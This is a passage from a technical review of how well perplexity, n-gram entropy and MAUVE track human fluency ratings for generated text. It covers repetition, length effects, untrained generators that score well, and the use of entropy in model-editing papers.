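Correlations were much lower in a 2025 test that included three chat models. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* used human ratings of output from GPT-3.5, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and older BART systems. The systems either reversed the sentiment of a sentence or removed its toxicity. GPT-2 perplexity had a Pearson correlation with the fluency ratings of 0.13 for English sentiment and 0.06 for English detoxification. In Hindi and Bengali, the values ran from −0.11 to 0.17, all close to zero.

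Fine-tuning the multilingual model mGPT on the target style helped only in some languages. After fine-tuning, correlations between perplexity and human fluency ratings were 0.17 to 0.23 in Hindi and Bengali. In English, they fell from 0.08 to 0.04 for sentiment and from 0.05 to 0.00 for detoxification.

These chat models are old by late 2026 standards. Newer models make fewer obvious errors, so there is probably even less for perplexity to detect.

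Some recent work tests perplexity only as part of a larger score. In *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation*, Meisenbacher, Christopher and colleagues (2026) studied programs that rewrite a text with random noise to protect the writer's privacy. They combined six metrics, including perplexity, into a score for how acceptable a rewrite is. When 294 people chose the most acceptable of three rewrites, they picked the highest-scoring one 48.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This is weak evidence about perplexity itself, because perplexity has only about a sixth of the weight in the score and the instructions also asked people to consider privacy and meaning.

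### How much a narrow range of quality explains

One explanation for this pattern is that perplexity separates broken text from fluent text well but ranks fluent texts poorly. Correlations would then be high when the pool contains gibberish and low when every system writes well. However, a narrow range of quality also lowers correlations, even if the score is equally accurate for good and bad text.

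To see why, suppose that a score equals a multiple of the human rating plus some noise, and that the noise is the same size throughout. If the standard deviation of the ratings shrinks to a fraction $u$ of what it was, the useful part of the score shrinks by the same fraction, but the noise doesn't. The old correlation $r$ and the new one $r'$ are then related by

$$\frac{r'}{\sqrt{1-r'^2}} = u \cdot \frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

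For example, halving the spread of the ratings turns a correlation of 0.8 into 0.55.

The highest correlation, a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between average log-probability and fluency, comes from a set of texts whose ratings covered the full scale from worst to best. *ContextBench* (2025) studies methods for changing a text so that it activates a chosen feature inside a language model. Five people rated 80 texts, 20 from each of four methods. The average of their ratings had a reliability of 0.95, which would cap the correlation at about 0.97.

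If the spread of those ratings were a sixth as large, the formula would give a correlation of about 0.42, close to the figure in the detoxification study. The comparison is rough because the formula applies to Pearson correlations. The correlation of 0.94 supports using perplexity to discard gibberish from a pool like this one, but it provides little evidence about whether perplexity can be used to choose between two well-written passages.

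Kann and colleagues also report results for each compression system, which allows a stricter test. The table below uses average log-probability from the whole-word model. The predictions come from applying the formula to 0.40, the correlation for all the compressions together.

| System | Mean rating (1 to 3) | Variance of ratings | Predicted correlation | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
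| All four | 1.59 | 0.33 | | 0.40 |
| ILP | 2.22 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| T3 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| SEQ2SEQ | 1.51 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| NAMAS | 1.30 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Kann and colleagues give the variances for ILP and SEQ2SEQ. The other variances can be calculated from their mean squared errors, because the mean squared error of a best-fit line equals the variance times $1-r^2$.

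The formula works well for T3 and NAMAS. NAMAS has the narrowest range because almost all of its output is bad. A pool of uniformly broken text therefore causes the same problem as a pool of uniformly fluent text, and the correlation is higher when a pool contains both.

The predictions are too high for the other two systems. ILP's ratings vary slightly more than those of the whole pool, yet its correlation is lower than the pool's. SEQ2SEQ's correlation is 0.17 below the prediction, far more than chance would explain with 767 compressions. Rare words account for part of this gap, since SLOR raises SEQ2SEQ's correlation from 0.13 to 0.26. ILP and SEQ2SEQ also shorten sentences only by deleting words, while T3 and NAMAS can introduce new words. With four systems, this pattern could be a coincidence.

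The formality study's results are also mixed. The five systems with the lowest perplexity for formal rewrites have an average within-system correlation of 0.05 for informal rewrites, compared with 0.29 for the other three, as the explanation predicts. For formal rewrites, the two groups' averages are nearly the same, at 0.38 and 0.37. The highest correlation overall is 0.62, for HIGH, one of the more fluent systems.

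### Weak correlations that a narrow range can't explain

When a score correlates weakly with human ratings, testing a second method on the same texts can help show whether the score is weak or the texts differ too little in quality. If the texts are too similar, or the ratings too noisy, every method should correlate weakly with them. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* includes such a comparison, with GPT-4 rating fluency directly. On English detoxification, GPT-4's correlation with people was only 0.16, so the human ratings may have contained little that any score could predict. On English sentiment transfer it was 0.43, compared with 0.13 for GPT-2 perplexity. People saw differences in fluency there that GPT-4's ratings partly reflected and perplexity mostly did not.

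A wide range of quality doesn't guarantee a strong correlation, either. In *Correspondence Between Perplexity Scores and Human Evaluation of Generated TV-Show Scripts*, Keukeleire, Viering and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the sitcom *Friends* and used it both to write new scenes and to score them. They had 226 people rate eight generated scenes and two real ones for realism, coherence and creativity, which are related to fluency but broader. They calculated perplexity by raising 2, instead of $e$, to the power of the model's loss, which makes the values lower than usual but doesn't change their order.

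Real episodes had perplexities of 4.9 to 5.9, and the two real scenes got the highest ratings on all three qualities. Generated scenes with a perplexity of 5.2 scored poorly on realism and coherence, and those at 7.9 scored worse. The most realistic and coherent generated scenes had perplexities of about 2. Keukeleire and colleagues suggest that human writers choose unlikely words for their meaning, whereas random sampling picks unlikely words that seldom make sense.

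Among the generated scenes, lower perplexity mostly went with better ratings for realism and coherence. This relationship does not hold when human writing is included, because it was less predictable than the best generated scenes but more convincing. It also does not hold for the generated texts with the very lowest perplexities, which only repeated between one and five words. The researchers left those texts out of the survey.

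## Texts that score well on perplexity and read badly

The *Friends* texts with the lowest perplexities only repeated a few words, and much larger reference models also give repetitive text low perplexity. Perplexity also changes with a passage's length and punctuation, which have little to do with how well it reads.

### Length, repetition and punctuation

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 texts from WikiText-2, a set of well-edited Wikipedia articles. The scores varied with length, so they didn't measure quality alone. Most texts shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, while longer texts had lower ones. The scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens.

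One example shows why longer passages can have lower perplexity. A sentence about Nero's popular rulings has a perplexity of 77.3, and "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity" has 187.9. Together they have 60.6, which is lower than either sentence alone. The first sentence's probabilities haven't changed, so the second must have a perplexity of about 40 when it follows the first, partly because Nero's name is much easier to predict the second time. Comparisons are therefore safer when researchers cut all passages to the same length.

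Repetition has a stronger effect, because a model can predict a copy from the original. Take the four-token example with a perplexity of 4.47 and write it out twice. If each repeated token gets a probability of 0.9, the logarithms add up to −6.41 instead of −5.99, but there are now eight tokens to average over:

$$\exp\left(\frac{6.41}{8}\right) \approx 2.23$$

Ten copies would lower the perplexity to 1.28. Wang and colleagues tested this on real text by repeating the end of each Wikipedia passage.

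| Change to the text | Mean perplexity | Texts whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | |
| Last token repeated once | 235 | 70% |
| Last token repeated 3 times | 88 | 25% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated once | 36 | 2% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

After one token was repeated, perplexity rose in 70% of the texts, but mean perplexity fell. The share of texts is better evidence here because the mean depends heavily on a few extreme values. Perplexity therefore usually worsens after a small slip such as a doubled full stop, but it improves once the text starts to loop.

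Punctuation can lower perplexity because some marks are easy to predict. Suppose a ten-token sentence has a perplexity of 100 and its full stop has a probability of 0.5. Without the full stop, the perplexity is 154, although few readers would think the sentence much worse. In a slightly different selection of the Wikipedia texts, removing the last punctuation mark raised the mean perplexity from 169 to 280, and removing all punctuation raised it to 690. Extreme values dominate these means too, so the change in a typical text may be much smaller.

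### Why the most predictable text is not the most natural

A generator can produce very predictable text by always choosing likely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compares several ways of choosing tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token every time. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once and looks for the most probable complete text. Pure sampling draws from the model's full distribution, and top-k sampling draws from the $k$ most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, 95% in this paper.

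GPT-2 Large continued 5,000 web page openings with each method, adding up to 200 tokens to each, and then scored the results. The last column below counts passages that end with a phrase repeated at least three times.

| Method | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Top-k (k = 40), temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
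| Top-k (k = 40) | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

The two methods with the lowest perplexity produce repetitive loops most often. Pure sampling instead produces incoherent text and invented words such as "umidauda". Nucleus sampling comes closest to human text in perplexity and also did best on HUSE, which uses human ratings and model probabilities to tell human text from machine text. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, compared with 0.67 for pure sampling and 0.19 for top-k sampling with $k = 40$. Because HUSE relies partly on the model's probabilities, it is not independent evidence against low perplexity.

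Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more probable. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including random ones.

Even a perfect language model would give its highest probability to an unusual text. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which has a perplexity of 1.11 but occurs only about once in 38,000 tries. A typical sequence has about ten tails and a perplexity of about 1.38. Similarly, most words in ordinary writing are fairly easy to predict but some are not, so a long passage with no surprising words is rare.

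Holtzman and colleagues conjecture another reason, which their experiments don't test. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, they suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so they tend not to write sentences in which every word is predictable. If so, larger models trained to predict one word at a time are unlikely to solve the problem.

### Ratings that rise with likelihood and then fall

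Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how human ratings of text change with its likelihood. They selected 100 continuations written by GPT-2 Large, from very improbable to very probable, and had a pool of 146 crowdworkers rate their quality on a five-point scale. Ratings rose with likelihood until the log-probability reached −58.09, then fell. For the 30-token continuations used in their experiments, that is a perplexity of about 7.

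In one of their examples, the prompt is about the Atlanta Falcons' 4–0 start to a football season. A reasonable continuation has a log-probability of −74 (a perplexity of about 12), while one that repeats the prompt has a log-probability of −14 (a perplexity of about 1.6). For another prompt, a continuation that breaks down into strings of letters has a log-probability of −229 (a perplexity of about 2,000).

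The location of the peak is uncertain. Each point on the curve is an average over only five sentences, and raters agreed little, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20 even when the researchers converted the ratings to pairwise preferences. The peak may also vary by prompt. For some prompts, almost none of the model's samples were beyond −58.09, while for others nearly half were.

Fewer than 0.5% of samples from the unmodified model were beyond the peak. Perplexity can therefore work quite well on ordinary samples but fail once researchers change the model or its sampling settings in a way that makes the text more predictable. If a pool contains many passages from both sides of the peak, the correlation between perplexity and quality can also be close to zero even though the two are closely related.

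Likelihood also failed to reflect differences that raters noticed. Zhang and colleagues designed a sampling method that favored likely passages but rejected any above the likelihood at which ratings peaked. Raters consistently scored its output below that of temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling. To find out why, the researchers paired passages of equal likelihood, one sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and the other from the unmodified model. Raters clearly preferred the passages sampled at 0.7.

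The Mistral-7B rewrites in *Please Make it Sound like Human* had much lower perplexity than the human references and may be a recent example of text that is too predictable. They were also longer (78 words on average, compared with 51) and less lexically diverse (0.51, compared with 0.78). Longer texts tend to have lower perplexity and to reuse more words, so length probably explains part of both differences. The study had no human raters, so it doesn't show that people liked the rewrites less.

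### Why a generator can win by writing one passage

Franca and Tong show that the same problem exists for whole sets of passages. Their formula for generative perplexity, with $G$ for the generator and $R$ for the reference model, comes from splitting the average negative log-probability of the passages into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}[-\ln R(x)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}[-\ln G(x)]}_{\text{entropy } H(G)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\left[\ln \frac{G(x)}{R(x)}\right]}_{\text{divergence } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)}$$

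Suppose only three passages exist, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One generator writes them with exactly these probabilities, and another always writes the first passage.

| Generator | Entropy | Divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference model | 1.03 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Always writes the likeliest passage | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The second generator matches the reference model less closely but scores better. This is true in general, because the total is an average of $-\ln R(x)$ over the generator's passages, and an average can't be lower than its smallest value. A generator that writes only the passage with the highest probability under $R$ therefore gets the best possible score. Franca and Tong also show that moving probability toward that passage improves the score at every step.

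The divergence does not prevent this, because it does not separately penalize a generator for leaving out most of what people write. It is large only when the generator writes text to which the reference model assigns low probability. Kornhardt and colleagues found that generative perplexity also favors the reference model's own text. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found the same bias toward fine-tuned versions of the reference model. Under the original GPT-2 Medium, text from the fine-tuned Medium had a perplexity of 17.5 and text from the fine-tuned Large had 19.1. Under OPT-2.7B, an outside model, the order was reversed, with 19.1 for Medium and 17.2 for Large.

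Human ratings have the same weakness when people judge passages one at a time. A generator that produced the same excellent passage every time would get the highest possible average rating. Readers can notice repetition within a passage, but they have to see several passages to notice repetition across them.

### Good scores without a trained model

To show that this matters in practice, Franca and Tong built four generators that use only the frequencies of tokens and phrases in a collection of text. They compared these with twelve trained generators, mostly diffusion models, using 1,024 passages of up to 1,024 tokens from each. GPT-2 Large was the reference model.

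They also report unigram entropy, a common check against repetition. It measures how evenly a passage spreads its tokens over different types:

$$H_{\text{uni}} = -\sum_w \hat{p}(w) \ln \hat{p}(w)$$

Here $\hat{p}(w)$ is the share of the passage's tokens that are $w$. The last column of the table gives the MAUVE score (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, *MAUVE*, 2021), which compares a set of passages with human text. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

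| Source | How it writes | Perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Human-written web pages | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Periodic-400 | Cycles through the 400 most common tokens in a fixed order | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Mirror-5000 | Draws half a passage at random from the 5,000 most common tokens, then copies it | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | Joins random five-token phrases from the 5,000 most common | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
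| Top-64 IID | Draws each token independently from the 64 most common | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |

The twelve trained generators had perplexities of 19.3 to 110.5. Periodic-400 scored better than eleven of them, although it always writes the same list of 400 tokens, which begins with a comma, "the" and a full stop. The first 400 tokens are probably very hard for GPT-2 to predict, but the other 624 only repeat them.

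An entropy check would catch some of these generators. Phrase bank and Top-64 IID fall below the trained generators' entropy range of 5.18 to 5.64, and Periodic-400 falls above it. But it would miss Periodic generators with other list lengths, which had entropies inside that range and perplexities of only 4.7 to 7.1, far below that of human text.

He and colleagues had found something similar with random sequences of common four-token phrases. Sequences built from the ten most common phrases had a GPT-2 Large perplexity of 4.5, compared with 25.6 for real Wikipedia paragraphs. With 100 phrases to choose from, the perplexity was still only 18.2. GPT-2's probabilities were highest at the end of each phrase, which suggests that its predictions depended mainly on the last few tokens and little on whether the whole text made sense.

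Trained models can drift in the same way as these generators, which nobody would use in practice. Researchers choose how many steps a diffusion model takes to revise its text. For two of the models Franca and Tong tested, CoBit-M and ELF-B, more steps brought perplexity below that of human text, but a separate measure showed the output becoming less like human text. CoBit-M's passages became more similar to one another, while individual passages from ELF-B became more repetitive.

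### How people ranked the trained generators

Franca and Tong also asked nine people to compare 35-word excerpts from the twelve trained generators and real web pages. The raters chose the more fluent, natural and coherent of two excerpts, or skipped the pair. The researchers turned 300 of these choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They left out the four untrained generators because those produce obviously incoherent text.

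ELF-M and Plaid came first and second, with perplexities of 22.0 and 20.7. MDLM and SEDD took the last two places, both with perplexities of about 110. The clear exception was CoBit-M, which came ninth of the twelve despite having the lowest perplexity, 19.3.

The Spearman correlation between lower perplexity and higher human ratings, calculated from the published figures, is 0.66. Without CoBit-M it would be 0.89. Perplexity ranked most of these systems fairly well, but CoBit-M, which had the best perplexity, had much worse human ratings than its rank implied. With only twelve systems, the 95% confidence interval for 0.66 is roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

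Franca and Tong recommend replacing generative perplexity with a language model that judges pairs of passages, but their preferred judge, Nemotron, has a correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings, practically the same as perplexity's. Nemotron's advantage is that it ranked every untrained generator below every trained one.

The human study is also small, with only 41 to 49 comparisons per source. Raters put two generators above real text. They saw only 35 words at a time, while perplexity covered passages of up to 1,024 tokens, so they could not penalize text that became incoherent later.

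### Comparing with the perplexity of human text

Holtzman and colleagues propose aiming for the perplexity of comparable human text instead of the lowest value. In their experiment, this criterion correctly rules out greedy decoding and beam search, and it favors nucleus sampling. Using it requires human passages of the same kind and length, scored in the same way.

Text can match human perplexity and still make no sense. Pillutla and colleagues built a generator that picks the first 15% of its tokens at random, then chooses the rest to bring the perplexity as close as possible to that of human text. The two perplexities differed by only 0.05, but the passages were gibberish and had a MAUVE score of 0.06. Because perplexity averages over tokens, a mixture of nonsense and repetition can score the same as a passage of moderately predictable words.

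Subtracting the perplexity of human text from that of generated text also causes a problem of scale. In Pillutla and colleagues' tests with GPT-2 XL, the perplexity of greedy text was 11.3 below that of human text and the perplexity of purely sampled text was 19.3 above it, so the repetitive greedy text appeared closer. If human text had a perplexity of about 12.4, as in Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, the greedy text's perplexity was roughly a tenth of the human figure and the sampled text's was about two and a half times it. Comparing logarithms would correctly place the sampled text closer to human text.

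The perplexity of human text may not be exactly the right target for quality, either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, ratings peaked at a perplexity of about 7, lower than the 12.4 for human text under the same GPT-2 model. The comparison is rough because the texts and lengths differ, but people may prefer machine text that is slightly more predictable than human writing.

### Adding a diversity check

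Many recent papers report unigram entropy next to generative perplexity. *UNIFUSION* (2026), which adapts ordinary language models into diffusion models, describes each measure as insufficient on its own. One model in its comparison had an entropy of 5.51, close to that of human web text, but its output read like noise and had a perplexity of 494.

Reporting both perplexity and entropy still leaves many comparisons undecided. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, point out that if entropy falls by $\delta$ per token and the divergence from the reference model stays the same, perplexity is multiplied by $e^{-\delta}$. A drop of 0.3 would therefore lower perplexity by 26% without bringing the text closer to the reference model's distribution. In their tests of three diffusion models, small changes in temperature reversed the ranking, although none of the settings produced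 obviously degenerate text.

Their solution is to run each generator at many temperatures and plot perplexity against entropy. Researchers can then compare generators at the same entropy, preferably within the range of human text. Most web pages in their sample had a unigram entropy between 5.2 and 5.7. Which generator does best can still depend on the point of comparison. A model called Duo did best at the typical entropy of human text, but another, CANDI, did best at the perplexity of human text.

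This method relies on the assumption that a generator with higher unigram entropy also produces more varied passages. Pynadath and colleagues defend the assumption by showing that unigram entropy sets an approximate upper limit on the variety of whole passages. But an upper limit doesn't guarantee any variety. Periodic-400, for example, has high unigram entropy but produces only one passage.

Franca and Tong therefore also measure position-wise entropy, which compares the tokens that different passages have at the same position. It is zero for Periodic-400. Dividing perplexity by the exponential of this entropy removes the advantage of writing the same passage every time, but it rewards passages that differ from one another even when each repeats itself. Mirror's tokens vary from passage to passage at every position, although the second half of each passage copies the first. On the adjusted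 score, Mirror beats every trained diffusion model in the comparison.

### Comparing whole distributions

MAUVE instead compares a large set of generated passages with a large set of human ones. It first uses a language model, GPT-2 Large by default, to turn each passage into a vector. It then groups similar vectors into clusters, typically 500, and calculates the share of the human passages and the share of the machine passages that fall into each cluster. The human shares form the list $P$, and the machine shares form the list $Q$.

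The program looks for two kinds of error. A generator may write passages unlike anything people write, or fail to write passages that people do write. The divergence between $P$ and $Q$ could measure both, but it becomes infinite when a cluster contains passages from only one source. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each list with mixtures of the two, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$. Each value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives a point on a curve:

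$$\left(e^{-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\right)$$

The constant $c$ is usually 5. The MAUVE score is the area under the curve, which is 1 if the two lists are identical and close to 0 if they hardly overlap.

GPT-2 XL scored 0.02 on MAUVE with greedy decoding, 0.88 with pure sampling and 0.94 with nucleus sampling, the order Pillutla and colleagues expected from earlier research. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), a longer follow-up, reports that the score falls steadily as GPT-2's texts get longer, while the other measures compared don't show this decline.

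Pillutla and colleagues also compared MAUVE with human choices. Crowdworkers picked the more human-like of two continuations, and the researchers used these choices to rank eight combinations of GPT-2 size and sampling method. MAUVE's Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.95, against 0.81 for the difference in perplexity between generated and human text. Both correlations are high, and with eight systems, a few changes in rank account for the difference. The comparison also left out greedy decoding, where the two measures disagree most.

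MAUVE did worse on Franca and Tong's twelve generators. In their published figures, its correlation with the human ratings was 0.39, lower than perplexity's 0.66. The two tests used different models and raters, and both had few systems, so neither settles which score matches human ratings more closely.

MAUVE scores also depend on the model that supplies the vectors. Tianxing He and colleagues replaced ten consecutive tokens in each human passage with random ones. With GPT-2 vectors, MAUVE fell from 0.96 to 0.95 when the random tokens were at the start, 0.90 in the middle, and 0.005 at the end. MAUVE uses the vector of the last token, which in GPT-2 seems to reflect mostly nearby context. With vectors from RoBERTa, a model that uses the words on both sides of each token, the score dropped to 0.10 or less in all three cases.

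MAUVE scores from different papers are hard to compare because smaller samples give higher scores. Every generator that Franca and Tong tested had a higher MAUVE with 128 passages than with 1,024, and Duo fell from fourth place to eighth as the sample grew. MAUVE also can't score a single passage, so it can't be used to filter out bad ones.

Franca and Tong's compression-based measure helps explain why raters and distribution scores can disagree. They fit one compressor to human text and another to a generator's text, then count the extra bits each needs for the other's text. ELF-M's passages needed only 0.050 extra bits per byte under the human-text compressor, but human text needed 0.181 under ELF-M's. ELF-M's passages therefore resemble human writing locally but cover less of its variety. Raters put ELF-M first, but they saw only short excerpts and so could not notice the missing variety.

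## N-gram entropy as a fluency score

N-gram entropy extends unigram entropy from single tokens to runs of two or more tokens. Papers on model editing have reported it as a fluency score since 2022, but its inventors intended it to measure how varied a chatbot's replies are.

### From varied replies to fluent passages

Dialogue models of the late 2010s tended to give safe, bland answers. Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, developed a training method to make replies more varied, and they needed a way to measure the result. An existing measure, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-grams by the total number of n-grams, so it ignores how often each one occurs. Their example is a text of 100 tokens that contains only A and B. Distinct-1 is 2/100 = 0.02 if each token occurs 50 times,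 and also if A occurs once and B 99 times, although most people would call the first text more diverse. They proposed entropy instead:

$$\mathrm{Ent}_n = -\frac{1}{\sum_w F(w)}\sum_w F(w)\log\frac{F(w)}{\sum_w F(w)}$$

Here $F(w)$ is the number of times the n-gram $w$ occurs. With base-2 logarithms, the even text has an entropy of 1 bit and the lopsided text has an entropy of 0.08 bits.

They tested several models on 2,000 prompts from Reddit and measured the entropy of four-word runs in the replies. A standard model's replies had an entropy of 6.81, their best method's had 8.13 and human replies had 9.57. These values must describe all the replies pooled together, because no sentence in the data is longer than 53 words. A single reply therefore has at most 50 four-word runs and an entropy of at most $\log_2 50$, or 5.64 bits. The measure rises when replies differ from one another, whether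 or not each one is well written.

A dull reply can also be fluent. To the question "Why would he throw a lighter at you?", the standard model replied "I don't know." One of the more varied models replied "Though he didn't use a potato." The study's human judges compared replies for informativeness and relevance, not fluency. They preferred the best method's replies to the standard model's in only about 53% of comparisons on each quality, despite the large gap in entropy.

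### The formula in editing papers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the measure to single passages and used it to monitor fluency. Their paper introduced ROME, a method that overwrites one fact by changing the weights of one layer, and a set of false facts for testing it. An edited model might claim, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The researchers had each edited model write about the subject of the edit, then computed the entropy of the text's bigrams (two-word runs) and trigrams (three-word runs):

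$$H_n = -\sum_k f_n(k)\log_2 f_n(k)$$

where $f_n(k)$ is the share of the passage's n-grams that are $k$. They reported a weighted average of $H_2$ and $H_3$, which drops when text is repetitive.

The paper doesn't give the weights. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, print them as 2/3 for bigrams and 4/3 for trigrams and add the two products. But these weights total 2, so adding the products gives twice the average. The scale is also unusual, since Meng and colleagues report values such as 621.9. No passage could have an entropy of 621.9 bits, but 6.219 bits is what about 75 equally frequent n-grams would give, which is realistic for their passages of roughly 60 to 90 words. If 6.219 were the sum instead of the average, the passages would have the variety of only about nine n-grams. The published scores therefore fit this formula:

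$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{3}H_2 + \frac{4}{3}H_3\right) = 100 \times \frac{H_2 + 2H_3}{3}$$

"The cat sat on the mat" has five bigrams, all different, so its bigram entropy is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits. Its four trigrams are also all different, so its trigram entropy is 2 bits. Together, these give a score of 211. "Mat the on sat cat the" gets the same score, because reversing a text reverses each n-gram but leaves the counts unchanged. "The cat the cat the cat" scores 99, and one word repeated six times scores 0.

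Grammar and meaning affect n-gram entropy only if they change how often n-grams recur. The untrained samplers that had high unigram entropy benefited from this weakness.

### Longer passages can score higher

A passage of $N$ words has $N-n+1$ n-grams. Its entropy is highest when all of them are different:

$$H_n \le \log_2(N-n+1)$$

The highest possible score is therefore 559 for 50 words, 662 for 100 words and 763 for 200 words. Each doubling of the length adds about 100 points, far more than the differences between most editing methods' scores.

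This ceiling also means that repeating a passage doesn't lower its score. A 50-word passage with no repeated n-grams scores 559, and the same passage written out twice scores 564, because each n-gram keeps nearly the same share of the total and the join between the copies adds a few new ones. Further copies leave the score at about 564. The repetition is visible only when the score is compared with those of other passages of the same length. For example, 100 words without repetition score 662.

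Length may have affected the results in *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*. Liu and colleagues made 100 edits to Llama-2-7B and had it write up to 100 tokens after each one. They report entropy without multiplying it by 100. Entropy was 5.36 for the unedited model and 5.65 after editing with their method, the highest value in the comparison. They conclude that their edited models tend to write fluent, coherent text.

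One of their published examples suggests another explanation. Asked for the home city of a film festival, the unedited model wrote 34 words and stopped, while the edited model wrote 71 before reaching the token limit. Calculated over words, without punctuation, the first answer's entropy is 5.01, the maximum for its length. The second answer's is 6.07, despite repeating a few phrases. If the edited model generally wrote longer answers, its entropy could have risen without any improvement in fluency.

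Short answers also have low entropy, which can be mistaken for damage. With an editor called WISE, the same model's output had an entropy of only 2.60. That could mean severe repetition, but a fluent answer of eight words would score about 2.66. Comparing passages of equal length, or reporting length next to entropy, would show which explanation is right.

### What human raters noticed

Meng and colleagues checked their results with 15 volunteers, who compared passages about 50 inserted facts. For each fact, they saw one passage from unedited GPT-2 XL, one from the model after a ROME edit and one from the model after constrained fine-tuning. Constrained fine-tuning trains the model on the new fact but limits how much each weight can change. Each volunteer ranked the passages for ten facts, once for consistency with the new fact and once for fluency, which gave 150 rankings of each kind.

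The raters were 1.8 times more likely to judge ROME more consistent than constrained fine-tuning, but 1.3 times less likely to judge it more fluent. The two methods had almost the same entropy, 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning, with overlapping confidence intervals. Meng and colleagues concluded that ROME causes some loss of fluency that "our entropy measure does not discern".

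The difference in fluency may be partly due to chance. If 1.3 is the ratio of preferences, about 85 rankings favored constrained fine-tuning and 65 favored ROME. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur more than 10% of the time. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that entropy missed a real difference between the two methods.

The individual passages are more informative. The table shows entropy scores calculated from four of the published samples, again without counting punctuation. Three people ranked each set.

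| Inserted fact | Source of passage | Words | Entropy score | Highest possible | Fluency ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tirana's twin city is Shanghai | ROME | 72 | 604 | 614 | Second twice, last once |
| Tirana's twin city is Shanghai | Constrained fine-tuning | 66 | 595 | 601 | First by all three |
| Marián Hossa plays baseball | ROME | 62 | 582 | 591 | First by all three |
| Marián Hossa plays baseball | Unedited GPT-2 XL | 78 | 576 | 625 | Last by all three |

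In the Tirana example, ROME's passage has the better entropy score, but raters liked it less. The passage starts with the language of Tirana's twin city and soon jumps to quotations about the Chinese economy. Raters may have disliked this jump, which hardly affects n-gram counts.

Entropy ranks the two passages about Hossa, a hockey player, in the same order as the raters, but by only 6 points. The unedited model's passage repeatedly states that he has never scored 30 goals, and this repetition lowers its score to 49 points below the maximum for its length. ROME's passage is only 9 points below its maximum. The gap between the scores is small because the repetitive passage is longer, so its maximum is higher.

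The instructions encouraged raters to consider repetition, among other things, and described one sample passage as the least fluent because its sentences were choppy, contradictory and highly repetitive and its topic changed at random. Entropy directly measures only one of these faults, the repetition. Rosati and colleagues later found a correlation of −0.57 between entropy and naturalness ratings.

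### Damage that entropy detects

Entropy detects models that keep repeating a word or phrase. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, unedited GPT-2 XL scored 626.6. The score fell to 383.0 after editing with a version of Knowledge Editor, which trains a second network to predict the weight changes. This is equivalent to going from 77 equally frequent n-grams to about 14.

Ordinary fine-tuning did similar damage to GPT-J, a larger model, lowering its score from 621.8 to 387.8. In one published sample, after an edit that changed the musician Garth Knox's birthplace to Frankfurt, the model wrote that his parents were from "Frankfurt Frankfurt Frankfurt Frankfurt Frankfurt Frankfurt". This text is clearly not fluent, and a drop of more than 200 points is too large to dismiss as noise.

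Smaller drops are harder to interpret. The standard version of Knowledge Editor scored 586.6 on GPT-2 XL, a drop of 40 points. One of its samples starts with ordinary sentences about Pierre Curie, then repeats the word "medicine". The average could come from a few such breakdowns among many normal passages, or from slightly repetitive or shorter text throughout. Reporting the share of passages of a fixed length that score below a threshold would help distinguish these cases.

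### How later papers use and question the score

Many editing papers have kept both the calculation and the name. *AlphaEdit* (2024), *SUIT* (2025) and *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) all list "Fluency (generation entropy)" among their metrics, but define it as a measure of excessive repetition. That definition is accurate, though "fluency" implies more than the absence of excessive repetition. *EAMET* (2025) describes the score more broadly, as a measure of the quality of generated text.

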